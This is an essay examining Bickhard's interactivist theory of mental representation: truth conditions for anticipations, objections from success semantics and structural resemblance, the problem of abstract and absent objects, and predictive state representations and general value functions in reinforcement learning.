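He also objects that the maze does not determine what the card should match. If the goal is to hit the wall at a certain point, a card that takes the car safely through the maze is the wrong card. Anything the car does would satisfy some possible goal, so there can be no mismatch without a particular goal.

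The objection about reading is easier to answer, because the peg and the steering can be part of the system along with the card. How the groove affects the wheels is then a fact about how the system works. Bickhard accepts that this would raise further issues, but he thinks the problem of the goal would remain.

Gładziejewski can say that the target is whatever the system's action concerns, since guiding action is half of his theory. He still has to explain why one result counts as a success and another as a failure. A street map may be perfect for a walker but useless to an engineer looking for water pipes. Defenders of structural resemblance in predictive models concede much of this when they judge a model by whether it is good enough for the organism's purposes. Structural resemblance can help determine content, but only if something else supplies a standard of success.

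### Beliefs and desires

Success semantics also explains content by successful action, but it defines success in terms of desires. The idea comes from a 1927 remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who suggested that a chicken believes certain caterpillars are poisonous if its actions are useful exactly when the caterpillars are poisonous. In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended this to all beliefs, proposing that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it leads to will fulfil the agent's desire, whichever desire the belief is combined with.

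An action's success usually depends on several beliefs at once, so it is not obvious which condition for success is the truth condition of which belief. Defenders reply that each belief contributes to many actions, alongside different beliefs each time, so one can work out its truth condition much as one solves simultaneous equations.

Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, concentrates on the harder problem of obstacles that the agent has not thought of. Someone may be right that there are cookies in the cupboard and still fail to get one because the door is locked. Whyte's answer is that they also believed nothing would get in their way, and that this belief was false. Nanay replies with a dilemma:

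- If the extra belief is one that people need in order to be motivated to act, there may be no such belief. Failing to expect an obstacle is different from believing that there is none, and people often attempt things that they think have only a chance of working.
- If the extra belief is whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, then true beliefs guarantee success merely by definition.

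An interactivist does not need the extra belief. An indication that a person can take a cookie has the content that the surroundings support the whole interaction, so it is false if the door is locked. The belief that there are cookies in the cupboard is still true, but it must involve other indications, such as an indication of what the person would find after unlocking the door.

Interactivism also avoids relying on the content of desires, because *O*, the set of indicated outcomes, determines what counts as success. Whyte has to explain what desires are about without referring back to beliefs. He suggested starting with basic desires, each of which is for whatever would make it go away and reinforce the behaviour that led to this. But imitation cherries could satisfy both conditions for a person who wants only real ones and cannot tell the difference. Interactivists have a similar problem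 if *O* contains a state that either a fly or a pebble could produce.

Nanay's solution is to limit the theory to the states that immediately guide action, which he does not count as beliefs, and to explain the content of other mental states differently. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the revised theory still fails. Bickhard could not accept the limit even if the revised theory worked, because he wants a single account of all representation.

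### Lucky strikes and cramps

Suppose someone flicks a dark pellet past a frog. The frog strikes at it, and a fly that the frog has not detected happens to cross the path of its tongue. A fly was in the right place at the right time, so the frog's indication was true by the interactivist truth condition. Many people would say instead that the frog was wrong and got lucky.

An interactivist can reply that luck affects whether a belief is knowledge, not whether it is true. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief about the time. An interactivist who gives this reply must also say that the pellet has no bearing on whether the frog was right, even though the frog struck because of it. If the pellet did matter, content would depend on what the frog had made contact with, and Bickhard would lose his distinction between contact and content. He can still say that the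 frog's general readiness to strike at things that look like the pellet is unreliable.

The case is harder to judge if truth also requires the strike to help keep the frog alive. Bickhard explains biological function in terms of contributions to an organism's continued existence. He recognises that accidental contributions challenge this explanation, but leaves them to later work. Until he says whether an accidental meal serves a function, this version of the truth condition doesn't clearly settle the pellet case.

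Now suppose a fly is within reach, but the frog's tongue cramps and misses it. If *i* is a proper strike, the frog never carried out *i*, and the indication was true because a proper strike would have caught the fly. If *i* is whatever the frog's body does when it tries to strike, the indication was false.

Treating *i* as a proper strike fits Bickhard's claim that the content of an indication concerns the environment, but it requires a standard for how frogs ought to strike, which the truth condition does not supply. The alternative needs no such standard, but it makes an indication about the pond false when a muscle fails. It would also mean that every failed action involves a false representation, which critics of success semantics find implausible. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* argues that Frank Ramsey's principle, properly understood, does not have this consequence.

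More plausibly, the indication was true and the frog struck badly. But the frog cannot immediately tell a bad strike from a false indication, since both leave it in a state outside *O*. This gives some support to Gładziejewski's warning that a practical error need not be a representational one. His own theory faces the same difficulty, because someone who fails to arrive may have had a bad map or misread a good one. Further attempts can help in both cases. A frog that misses flies wherever it goes has more reason to adjust its strike than to stop responding to flies.

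### Untried actions and useful mistakes

An indication that the frog never acts on still has a truth value, because its truth depends on what would happen if the frog did act. If the fly is sitting still behind a pane of glass, a strike would clearly fail, so the indication is false. If the fly would dodge half of all strikes, there may be no fact about whether an untried strike would have succeeded. An interactivist could count the indication as true if the strike would probably succeed, but that would require a threshold for "probably", and the frog could then act on a true indication and fail.

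Untried actions also show that truth and success differ on this account. A strike that never happens cannot succeed, so its success cannot be what makes the frog's indication true. The indication is true because of conditions in the pond, including where the fly is and how it would move. A correspondence theorist may say that this is simply correspondence to a fact. Interactivists can agree, as long as correspondence doesn't require the frog's internal state to resemble the fact.

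False beliefs that reliably bring success are more troublesome. Suppose a woman always walks round a marsh because she believes a hostile spirit lives there. The marsh is full of mosquitoes that carry malaria, so her detour keeps her healthy. Her anticipation that she will stay well if she goes round is true, but her belief about the spirit is false.

The interactivist's best reply is that her belief involves many other anticipations. She may expect to hear the spirit if she goes near the marsh at night, or to cross safely if she leaves an offering, and these anticipations are false. Whyte can make much the same reply, since his condition covers every desire she might combine with the belief. If she wanted to talk to the spirit, acting on her belief would not satisfy that desire.

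This reply makes the content of the belief depend on a large part of her situation knowledge. The interactivist then has to say which of her anticipations belong to the belief and which do not. It is unclear, for example, whether a neighbour who believes in the spirit but expects nothing from offerings shares her belief. And if a false belief differed from the truth in no possible interaction, the interactivist would have to call it true or deny that it had content of its own, whereas a correspondence theorist can say that it is false because there is no spirit.

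### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Biologists could say that the frog represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. The truth condition does not support "small dark moving thing", because those features explain what triggers the strike rather than what the frog anticipates. It does not support "fly" either, since a beetle might produce the same outcome. How close the content comes to "food" depends on which outcomes *O* contains, as with the swallowed pebble.

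Observers can test which outcomes matter to a frog by feeding it harmless pellets that fill its stomach but don't nourish it. If the frog learns to ignore them, some state that depends on nourishment probably affects its learning. If it keeps eating them until it starves, the frog may never detect the difference between pellets and food.

In that situation, the strikes reach an indicated outcome but do not help keep the frog alive, so Bickhard's two requirements for truth conflict. The frog also cannot detect an error after a strike, because it ends up in the state it was prepared for. If Bickhard says the indications are true, he keeps the link between content and what the frog can check, but he gives up the idea that a harmful meal is a mistake. If he says they are false, the frog's content depends partly on something it cannot check, which is his objection to Millikan. He could reply that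 an error need not be detectable every time, but this frog would never detect it.

Structural similarity does not determine whether the frog treats an object as a fly or as food, because a map of the frog's visual field could show where the object is without showing how the frog treats it.

### What a match explains

Correspondence becomes more useful when a system has many connected indications. Suppose a rat anticipates that turning left at the start of a maze will lead to water, and that turning right at the water will lead to cheese. One can draw this part of its situation knowledge as a diagram, with a dot for each internal state and an arrow for each turn that the rat expects to lead from one state to another. A second diagram can show the maze, with a dot for each place and an arrow for each turn from one place to another.

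Each place *p* puts the rat in an internal state *d*(*p*), which pairs the dots in the two diagrams. Suppose all the rat's anticipations are true. Then whenever its diagram has an arrow for some turn from *d*(*p*) to a state *t*, that turn leads from *p* to a place *q* for which *d*(*q*) = *t*. The rat's anticipations therefore preserve the structure of the maze for the turns they cover. Conversely, if the diagrams match in this way, the anticipations are true. For a connected set of anticipations, truth is therefore equivalent to this kind of structural similarity.

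This match cannot explain why the anticipations are true, because it is just the fact that they are true, but a separate structure can explain it. If the rat's place cells preserve the layout of the maze, the rat can use them to anticipate where a route it has never taken would lead. The new anticipation is true because the layout in the rat's brain resembles the layout of the maze. According to Miłkowski, a system that only stores the value of past choices has no information to use in a new situation.

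Interactivists need an explanation of this kind because truth can explain little about success on their account. Their definition almost guarantees that acting on a true indication succeeds. Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly objects that all theories that define content by success link the two too closely for content to explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that attributions of content can still provide good explanations of successful behaviour. The rat's map provides a further explanation of success, because one can describe its resemblance to the maze without mentioning whether any particular route succeeds.

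Interactivists can therefore accept correspondence as an explanation of why anticipations so often come true. The two accounts still differ on where representation begins. Gładziejewski would deny that a frog with only one indication represents its surroundings, because a single indication has too little internal structure to resemble anything. Bickhard can say that the frog does represent them, because the indication can already be false before the frog acts.

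## Whether anticipation can account for abstract and distant things

A frog can strike at a fly, so it is easy to see what the frog might anticipate. People also think about prime numbers, justice, dinosaurs and remote galaxies, which they cannot act on. A theory that explains the mind through action may therefore work for an animal's dealings with nearby things but fail for much of human thought. Philosophers call this the scaling-up problem.

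### Targets that send no usable signal

The best-known version of the problem comes from Clark and Toribio's *Doing without representing?* (1994). The paper responds to researchers who wanted to explain intelligent behaviour without internal representations, partly because some simple robots managed without them. As Facchin reconstructs the argument in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Clark and Toribio accepted that the robots needed no representations, because signals from the surroundings could guide them at every step. But they argued that other tasks are "representation-hungry" because those tasks concern something absent or abstract.

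An absent target, such as tomorrow's coffee or the number 3, sends no signal that someone could use to deal with it. An abstract target does send signals, but they are too varied to respond to directly. The pope's ring, robes and staff look nothing alike, so anyone who recognises them all as the pope's must group very different inputs together. Clark and Toribio also describe macaques that avoid fighting any monkey they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she may come to its aid. They still avoid the fight long after the grooming has stopped, so it seems something inside them must carry the information.

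Bickhard can agree that the macaques represent something, since he never wanted to give up representation. His difficulty is with what the representations can be about. Allen, Mirski and Bickhard (2024), in *Beyond the mirror*, treat it as a fundamental principle that people can represent only what they can interact with. This gives the objection a sharper form, because the following claims cannot all be true:

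- A system can represent only what it can interact with.
- Nobody can interact with the number 7, a dinosaur or a remote galaxy.
- People represent all of these.

Clark and Toribio can reject the first claim and say that an internal state stands in for the dinosaur. Bickhard cannot do this so easily, because he holds that stand-ins get their content from other representations. He mostly challenges the second claim, by looking for interactions where one might not expect them.

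*Representation-hunger reconsidered* (Degenaar and Myin, 2014) argues that thinking about absent and abstract things cannot settle the debate about representation, because whether such thinking requires representations depends on whether simpler cognition does. This is only limited help to Bickhard in resisting the original challenge. He already believes that simpler cognition requires representations, but he still has to show that the ones he finds in frogs can develop into thoughts about prime numbers.

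Facchin argues that the environment often provides information about an absent target. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at an airport about 60 kilometres from Milan on her first visit and wants to see the cathedral. She has no mental map of the city, but signs, metro maps, her phone and local people can get her there. An interactivist can say that each sign sets up an indication of what she can do next, but this doesn't explain why she follows the signs to the metro and ignores those to the toilets. Something in her must connect the metro with the cathedral. Facchin thinks this raises a good question, but not one he has to answer, since he only wants to show that the challenge rests on a false assumption. Interactivism has to answer it because it is a theory of representation.

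### A toy block

Bickhard begins with a child's toy block. The child can look at the side facing her, turn the block over, chew it or drop it. These interactions form a small web within her situation knowledge, in which she can get from any one to any other through intermediate steps. To look at the back, for example, she first turns the block over.

This web also survives many changes. If the child leaves the block in another room or puts it away in the toy box, she can still do everything she could do before, but she must first walk back or open the box. Crushing or burning the block destroys the web. A soap bubble also offers a child several interactions, but they would not survive storage in the toy box, so she anticipates different things from a bubble than from a block.

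Bickhard takes this model from Piaget and restates it in his own terms. On his account, seeing a block at a glance means setting up the whole web of anticipations, most of which the child will never act on. If the object is really a painted sponge, many of them are false, and she may find this out by squeezing it.

The model deals well with simple cases of absence. The child represents a block in a closed box as something she could reach, as with the frog's fly behind a leaf. The same explanation covers a shop on the other side of town. Roboticists can test ideas of this kind by building robots that use them, and *Interactivism in artificial intelligence (AI) and intelligent robotics* (Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov, 2006) surveys applications of interactivism in both fields.

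However, the web of anticipations does not distinguish the child's own block from an exact duplicate. If her brother secretly swaps them, all her anticipations about what she can do with the block remain true, though she is wrong to think it is the one her grandmother gave her. Bickhard writes in *Interactivism* that situation knowledge can also account for particular things, concepts and ideals, but he gives this claim a single sentence.

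Objects that no longer exist are even harder for the model to explain. Suppose the child knows that the block has burned. She no longer anticipates any interaction with it, yet she can miss it and remember correctly that it was red. The model explains what she represented before the fire but not what she represents now. Dinosaurs raise the same difficulty.

### The number three

Bickhard accounts for numbers by having one part of a system interact with another. He describes a routine that takes a goal and a way of pursuing it, tries three times, and then hands control to another process. A child might use it to open a stiff lid. The routine instantiates three, because it stops after the third attempt, but it does not represent three.

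Bickhard then adds a second system that interacts with the first much as the first interacts with the world. This second system can differentiate routines that stop after three attempts from those that do not, and it can form anticipations about them. People can therefore interact with instances of number in their own activities, so they do not need access to a separate realm of numbers.

Frege made a point that supports Bickhard's case for a second level, even though three blocks on a table also instantiate three. The same pile of cards is one pack and fifty-two cards, so its number depends on what one decides to count. It therefore makes sense to look for number in the activity of counting as well as in the things counted.

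It is less clear that the second level represents the number three rather than just the lid-opening routine. By Bickhard's own distinction between contact and content, a state does not represent three merely because an instance of three produced it. The second level's content depends on what it anticipates. If it anticipates only that the child will give up on the lid after one more failure, it represents something about the routine.

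The second level would need further abilities to get beyond this. If it could run two routines in step, one attempt of each at a time, and detect whether they finish together, it might anticipate that the lid routine will finish together with a routine for knocking three times on a door. The lid routine would finish together with exactly those routines that have three steps, whatever the steps consist of. An anticipation that holds for all of these routines is no longer specifically about lids.

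Suppose the second level can also add a step to any routine. It can then anticipate that a three-step routine with an extra step will finish together with a four-step one, which gives three a place in a sequence. Some philosophers of mathematics think that being the number three is just having that place. Bickhard does not make this argument himself, but one might use it to complete his sketch for small numbers. One would also have to explain how a second level acquires such abilities.

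On this reading, mistakes in arithmetic are easy to explain. If a boy believes that seven times eight is 54, he anticipates that seven rounds of an eight-step routine will finish at the same time as a 54-step routine. The seven rounds actually take 56 steps, as he can discover by counting. Theories that ground content in causes have more trouble explaining such a belief, because numbers do not cause anything.

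### Infinity

No routine can finish after infinitely many attempts, so infinity needs different treatment. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime suggests a possible approach, because it gives a procedure for finding new primes. The procedure multiplies together the primes on any finite list and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors must all be missing from the list.

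Suppose a student believes that 13 is the largest prime. He can test this by multiplying all the primes up to 13, adding one, and factoring the result. This gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Both factors are primes larger than 13, so his belief is false. The true belief that there are infinitely many primes can be an anticipation that this procedure would produce a new prime from any finite list of primes.

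This treats infinity as a procedure that one can always repeat. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held a similar view and regarded mathematics as a mental construction, but most mathematicians accept statements that fit this view less well. For example, many believe that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If they are wrong, there is a last pair, and someone searching for the next one would go on for ever without learning from the search that it would never succeed. A proof might settle the matter, but mathematicians usually distinguish between whether a statement is true and whether anyone can prove it.

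Large numbers also make it hard to explain arithmetical truth by what a system would do. Some numbers have more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no brain or computer could run Euclid's procedure on them. If the truth about these numbers depends on what a real system would do, there may be no such truth. We could appeal instead to an ideal system that never runs out of time or makes a mistake, but we need arithmetic to say what that system would do. This problem is close to Kripke's puzzle about what someone means by addition. Bickhard's account is therefore more promising as an explanation of how people come to think about numbers than of what makes arithmetic true.

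### Levels of knowing

The second level is part of a general theory in Robert Campbell and Bickhard's 1986 book *Knowing Levels and Developmental Stages*. The first level interacts with the environment, and each higher level interacts with the level below. A higher level can represent what the lower one only presupposes. For example, a two-year-old who looks for her block in the toy box acts as if it still exists. According to Allen and colleagues, she does not represent the block's permanence, because permanence belongs to the organisation of the whole web and she cannot interact with it directly. She will be able to represent it once she can reflect on how she deals with objects.

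Allen and colleagues apply the same scheme to a child's idea of herself:

1. At the first level, she distinguishes herself from other people and prefers, say, toy cars to dolls, but does not represent these facts.
2. At the second, she works out how to get other children to play cars with her, and so forms an identity.
3. At the third, she can compare that identity with others she might have.
4. At the fourth, she might notice that she often switches between identities.

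They know of no evidence for development beyond the fourth level, though nobody has directly investigated the question. They think the second level depends on changes in the maturing brain, possibly in the prefrontal loops that Bickhard also cites against predictive processing. The theory does not set an age for reflection, but they infer from children's behaviour that it begins at about three and a half to four.

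In 2018, Allen and Bickhard designed the Leaning Blocks task to test this. An experimenter holds a block at a 45-degree angle and asks a child whether it will fall or stay up when released. The experimenter repeats the question with a second block, then leans the two blocks against each other and asks again. Three-year-olds fail this last question, but four- and five-year-olds almost always get it right.

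Three-year-olds might fail simply because they have got used to answering "fall". To check this kind of explanation, Allen, Çelik and Bickhard ran a follow-up study in 2021. They added another task meant to require reflection, Candy Monster, and measured the children's inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility. They report that the results favoured reflection over these alternatives.

The experiments are good evidence that children become better at reasoning about unfamiliar relations between objects at around age four. They also suggest that this change goes beyond learning about beliefs and pictures, which the psychologist Josef Perner emphasises, because nothing in the Leaning Blocks task is a belief or a picture. They are weaker evidence that one part of the brain has begun to interact with another in the way the theory describes. The tasks also concern physical support, not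 number, so they provide little evidence about whether a second level can represent the number three.

The claim that toddlers cannot interact with relations is also questionable, because a three-year-old can lean two blocks together, remove one and watch the other fall. Allen and colleagues accept that children can learn any particular task without reflection, so they want the test to be unfamiliar. They also say that reflection only makes new learning possible, so a child who can reflect may still fail until she has learned what a task requires. Both points are reasonable, but together they make the theory compatible with both a young child who passes and an older child who fails, so a pattern of results across many tasks is more informative than any one task.

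In a standard false-belief task, a character puts a toy somewhere, someone moves it while the character is away, and children say where the character will look for it. Western children pass at about four, but Japanese children pass at six or later. In another version, a person promises to stay in one place and then moves. Japanese children seem to do better than Western children on this version, and they often explain their answers by mentioning the promise. Allen and colleagues suggest that children in both cultures can reflect but learn to reflect on different things. This is plausible, but it means that the age at which children pass a task doesn't directly measure when they begin to reflect.

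The question about content that came up with the number three applies to the whole hierarchy. If the second level interacts with the first, it might represent only that the child's anticipations about the block persist, not that the block does. An interactivist can reply that the second level deals with the block through the first, much as a driver feels the road through the steering wheel. This reply works when the first level can interact with the thing represented, as it can with a block in a box.

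### Logic and necessity

According to Allen and colleagues, the nervous system provides direct links only for the first two levels. People reach higher levels indirectly. Reflection changes how they act and speak, and they can then reflect on those changes. Language makes this much easier because it puts thoughts into an external form that people can inspect.

Allen and colleagues use Aristotle's logic as their example. Aristotle began by abbreviating the names in his arguments, and the abbreviations later became variables, as in "if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C". The variables let him represent the form that many different arguments shared. He could then study these forms and develop a system for reasoning about them, which Allen and colleagues place at the fourth level.

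The example suggests how someone might come to think about logical necessity. The argument works whatever replaces A, B and C, rather as the toy block's web of anticipations survives when the child moves the block. Bickhard also points out in *Interactivism* that anticipations are always about possibilities. But a strike is possible only in certain ponds, whereas a logical truth holds in every situation. Someone may be sure that no substitution will ever fail without understanding that no substitution could fail.

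A proof supplies this understanding. A student who sees why Euclid's division always leaves a remainder of one knows that no list of primes can be an exception, however many he has tried. Perhaps a higher level could represent the relevant features of the procedure, but the story of Aristotle does not explain how, because it describes only the order of his discoveries and not what went on in his mind when he recognised that an argument was valid.

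### Language and social conventions

Bickhard denies that language works by encoding thoughts in words. He starts from the fact that other people make a situation hard to judge, because what I can do with you depends on how you see the situation, including how you think I see it. We solve this problem if we arrive at views of the situation that fit together. Bickhard calls such a solution a situation convention. He builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions. Lewis defined conventions as regularities in behaviour, but a situation convention may exist between two people on a single occasion.

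An utterance changes a situation convention. When the chair of a meeting declares it open, everyone present can do things they could not do before. After somebody mentions a colleague, "she" can refer to that colleague. The effect depends as much on the existing situation as on the words, just as the value of a mathematical function depends on its input. Bickhard thinks utterances act on this shared situation, and not just directly on other people's minds, because someone can understand an order without obeying it, or a statement without believing it.

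The account works well for things that exist through social agreement. A debt consists largely of what two people can expect and demand of each other, so people can interact with it by paying, asking for more time or refusing. Justice is harder to explain this way. Children learn the rules of sharing by taking part in sharing, and later they can reflect on those rules and compare them with others. But a reformer may call a law unjust when everyone else accepts it, and she may be right even though she correctly anticipates that others will defend the law. An interactivist could say that she anticipates what people would accept after more reflection, but that is a substantive claim about justice and needs its own defence.

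Language also lets people rely on others who have seen or done things they have not. Allen and colleagues discuss a 2010 study by Ma and Ganea in which children saw an experimenter hide an object and then heard someone say that it was somewhere else. Three-year-olds trusted the speaker over what they had seen, but older children did not. On the interactivist explanation, the statement directly changes what a three-year-old takes the situation to be, because she cannot yet consider the statement separately from this effect.

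Yet other studies have found three-year-olds too sceptical, especially about historical and fantastical characters. Allen and colleagues suggest that the children have so little relevant experience of interaction that they have almost no anticipations for the words to change. They conclude that a child needs reflection even to represent such characters, but they do not explain what an older child anticipates when she thinks about Julius Caesar. Many three-year-olds can name several dinosaurs, and on this view they have presumably learned only what to say and do with toys and pictures. A critic could ask why the same is not true of adults.

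### Dinosaurs and verificationism

Verificationists hold that the meaning of a statement consists in the observations that would confirm it. Critics object that this turns statements about the past into statements about present evidence. Bickhard's theory appears to face the same objection. Suppose a palaeontologist believes that *Tyrannosaurus* lived in what is now Montana. She anticipates that digging in certain rocks will uncover certain bones, and that tests will date the surrounding layers to about 67 million years ago. If her belief consists of these anticipations, it seems to be about excavations and laboratories rather than an animal.

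An interactivist can reply that her belief, like the frog's indication, is about what the interaction presupposes, not its outcomes. Her dig will go as she anticipates only if the world contains the right bones, and those bones are there because the animals existed.

This reply is insufficient because the class *E*(*i*, *O*) for the dig also includes environments in which someone forged the bones and buried them. The palaeontologist's anticipations would be true in those environments, but her belief that *Tyrannosaurus* lived in Montana could be false. Further tests would rule out clumsy forgeries, but a perfect forgery would pass every test anyone could carry out now.

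Events that left no trace present a similar problem. A particular *Tyrannosaurus* either drank from a certain stream one morning or did not, even if this makes no difference to the outcome of anything anyone could do today. An interactivist could deny that there is a fact of the matter, but would then be accepting the verificationist's conclusion.

A better reply is that the palaeontologist's belief may concern what would have happened to someone in Montana 67 million years ago, since an indication can be true even if nobody acts on it. Let *e* be that past environment, *i* the act of approaching a certain large animal, and *O* the outcomes of meeting a *Tyrannosaurus*. The belief is true if *e* belongs to *E*(*i*, *O*). A modern forgery cannot make it true, because the forger has no effect on *e*. A belief about the traceless drink could also be true or false, since someone standing by the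 stream would either have seen it or not.

This removes the charge of verificationism but raises the question of how the palaeontologist's thought can be about *e* at all. A frog's indication concerns its present surroundings because it would act in them. The child could go to the toy box that holds her block. But no one can go to the past, so something other than a possible interaction must connect the palaeontologist with *e*.

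One candidate is the causal chain that runs from the animal through its fossil to her. Bickhard would count this as contact, and he denies that contact determines content. Another is the shared practice of dating events, which fits his theory of language better. People use it to talk about yesterday and last year, and they have extended it far beyond anything they can remember. But an interactivist would still need to explain how people can use it to refer to times that nobody could visit.

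Bickhard's example of the neutrino detector suggests dividing the problem into two steps. People first learn about a kind of thing by interacting with examples or traces of it, and then use that knowledge to study instances they cannot reach. Physicists can learn what fusion is partly from experiments on Earth, and then use the detector to study fusion at the centre of the sun. In the same way, people can learn about large reptiles from crocodiles, and about stars from the sun. Interactivism can explain much of the first step.

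They must then think of that kind of thing as existing at another place or time. The account of number might help here. If the second level can add a step to any routine, it might also represent that one could always extend a journey by another mile, or count back another day. People could then think of places and times beyond any they could reach. This would be a demanding extension of Bickhard's theory. He says in his 2009 article that a theory of representation must eventually explain far more than the block and the number three.

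## Artificial agents whose states are predictions of outcomes

It is easier to check whether a computer program has anything like an indication than whether a frog does, because the program's internal states can be inspected. The closest match in computer science is a proposal by Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, that an agent could keep track of its situation entirely through predictions about what would follow from its own actions. They had a different aim from Bickhard's, built on earlier work in machine learning, and did not cite him.

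### Tests in place of hidden states

An agent often cannot observe everything that matters, such as whether a door is locked. The standard solution is to give it a list of the hidden states the environment might be in. The agent assigns a probability to each and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A simpler agent remembers only its last few actions and observations.

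Littman and colleagues offered a third option, the predictive state representation, in which the agent's state is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as pushing a door and seeing it open. Its prediction is the probability of getting those observations in order if the agent takes those actions in order. The list of predictions counts as a predictive state representation only if it determines the prediction for every other test.

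Suppose a robot faces a door that is unlocked with probability 0.7. A push opens the door with probability 0.9 if it is unlocked and 0.1 if it is locked, perhaps because the latch is worn. Pushing does not change the lock, and the door swings shut again whenever it opens. The robot's prediction that a push would open the door is:

p = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If the robot pushes and the door stays shut, an agent with hidden states would first lower its probability that the door is unlocked to 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.34 = 0.206. It would then calculate a new prediction of 0.206 × 0.9 + 0.794 × 0.1, or about 0.26.

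The robot can get the same answer without considering the lock. The probability that one push fails and the next succeeds is 0.1 × 0.9 if the door is unlocked and 0.9 × 0.1 if it is locked. Both are 0.09. Dividing this by the probability that the first push fails gives the new prediction. The probability that one push succeeds and the next fails is also 0.09, so p − 0.09 is the probability that both succeed. The two update rules are therefore:

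- After a failed push: new p = 0.09 / (1 − p)
- After a successful push: new p = (p − 0.09) / p

One failure lowers the prediction from 0.66 to 0.26, and a second lowers it to 0.12. An initial success would instead raise it to 0.86. A failure followed by a success returns it to exactly 0.66.

Neither rule refers to the lock. The robot could estimate the 0.09 by pushing many doors twice and counting how often a success follows a failure. An observer who knows about locks can recover the probability that the door is unlocked from the robot's prediction, since (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.7. The prediction therefore contains all the robot's information about the lock, although nothing in the robot stands for a lock. This is close to the interactivist idea that an anticipation can concern a class of environments without describing what they have in common.

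### How many tests an agent needs

In their main theorem, Littman and colleagues prove that if a POMDP with *n* hidden states can model an environment, a linear predictive state representation with at most *n* tests can model it too. In a linear representation, the prediction for any test is a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests.

The proof describes each test by its probability of success from each hidden state. In the door example, with "unlocked" first, the test "push, opens" has the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and "push, stays shut" has (0.1, 0.9). With *n* hidden states, each test has *n* such numbers, so at most *n* tests can be linearly independent, and a weighted sum of these gives the numbers for any other test. For instance, two successful pushes in a row have the probabilities (0.81, 0.01), which equal 0.91 × (0.9, 0.1) − 0.09 × (0.1, 0.9). The same weights turn the robot's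 current predictions into its prediction for two successful pushes: 0.91 × 0.66 − 0.09 × 0.34 = 0.57. This linear form needs two tests for the door's two hidden states, but the robot only has to store one prediction because the two add up to 1.

Sometimes an agent needs far fewer tests if it can use more complicated calculations. In an example from the same paper, an agent occupies one of five positions in a row. One action, "float", moves it left or right at random. The other, "reset", sends it to the right-hand end, and produces a signal only if it was already there. The probability that a reset would produce a signal is 1 just after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, then falls gradually towards 0.2. Remembering a fixed number of recent steps is not enough, because the right prediction depends on the number of floats since the last reset.

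Two tests are enough, one that resets now and one that floats once more before resetting. The prediction for the first test is 0.5 after either one float or two, but the prediction for the second is 0.5 after one float and 0.375 after two, so the two predictions together distinguish the cases. The linear version needs five tests.

*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) notes that no POMDP with a finite number of hidden states can model certain systems that have a finite predictive representation. It also separates discovering which tests to use from learning the numbers that link them. Littman and colleagues had hoped that predictions would be easier to learn than hidden states, because an agent can compare predictions directly with what it observes, but they left this for later work.

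Research since then has been mostly mathematical. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) and *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) deal with learning to act well from limited experience. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) includes predictive states in a general theory of how little a robot needs to keep track of. *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalises predictive states to teams and games, where actions and observations need not alternate.

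### From prediction to choice

The robot at the door meets two of the three functional conditions for anticipation. Its prediction is specific to both an action and an outcome, and a failed push changes what it predicts next. But nothing described so far uses the prediction to select an action. Littman and colleagues say they leave out rewards because they consider only predicting an environment, not controlling it. A predictive state representation is therefore only part of an agent that anticipates.

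The missing part is not hard to add. For example, a robot might push the door if p is above 0.5 and look for a key otherwise. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop* combines a learned predictive model with a planner, and *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) considers how to include rewards in these representations. Rewards need care because a reward could depend on a hidden fact that does not affect the outcome of any test.

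The robot also needs a separate learning process to correct the rule itself. Without one, if the hinges rust and even an unlocked door usually sticks, the robot will keep using 0.09 in its calculations and attribute each failure to what an observer would call the lock.

A difference from Bickhard's theory remains even with these additions. As in predictive processing, a probability such as 0.66 counts as true or false only relative to a threshold. Here the threshold is 0.5, because the rule is to push when the probability is above that value.

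### General value functions

A test has a fixed sequence of actions, so it is poorly suited to predicting how long it would take to open the door by pushing repeatedly. General value functions, which Sutton and several colleagues introduced in 2011, can make such predictions. Each one specifies a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a signal to add up, and a condition for stopping. Its value is the total the agent should expect if it follows the policy from now until it stops. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to obtain reward, already used value functions to predict reward, but general value functions can predict any signal.

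If the robot's policy is to keep pushing until the door opens, and the signal is 1 for each push, then the value is the expected number of pushes. The average is 1.11 pushes if the door is unlocked and 10 if it is locked, so the value is 0.7 × 1.11 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.78. The value also depends only on the prediction p, because it equals (1 − p) / 0.09. After one failed push, the value rises to 8.17.

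The robot can learn such values without waiting for the door to open. The value before the first push should equal one push plus the 0.34 chance of failure times the value after a failure, or 1 + 0.34 × 8.17 ≈ 3.78. If the robot's estimates do not satisfy this relation, it can use the later estimate to correct the earlier one, a method called temporal-difference learning.

In 2014, Joseph Modayil, Adam White and Sutton reported that a small robot had learned about two thousand predictions of its own sensor readings and other signals, from a tenth of a second to eight seconds ahead. An ordinary laptop updated them more than ten times a second. Each prediction was about what would happen if the robot kept behaving as it was, so the predictions did not compare one action with another. A general value function comes closer to an indication if its policy is one the agent could follow but is not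 currently following.

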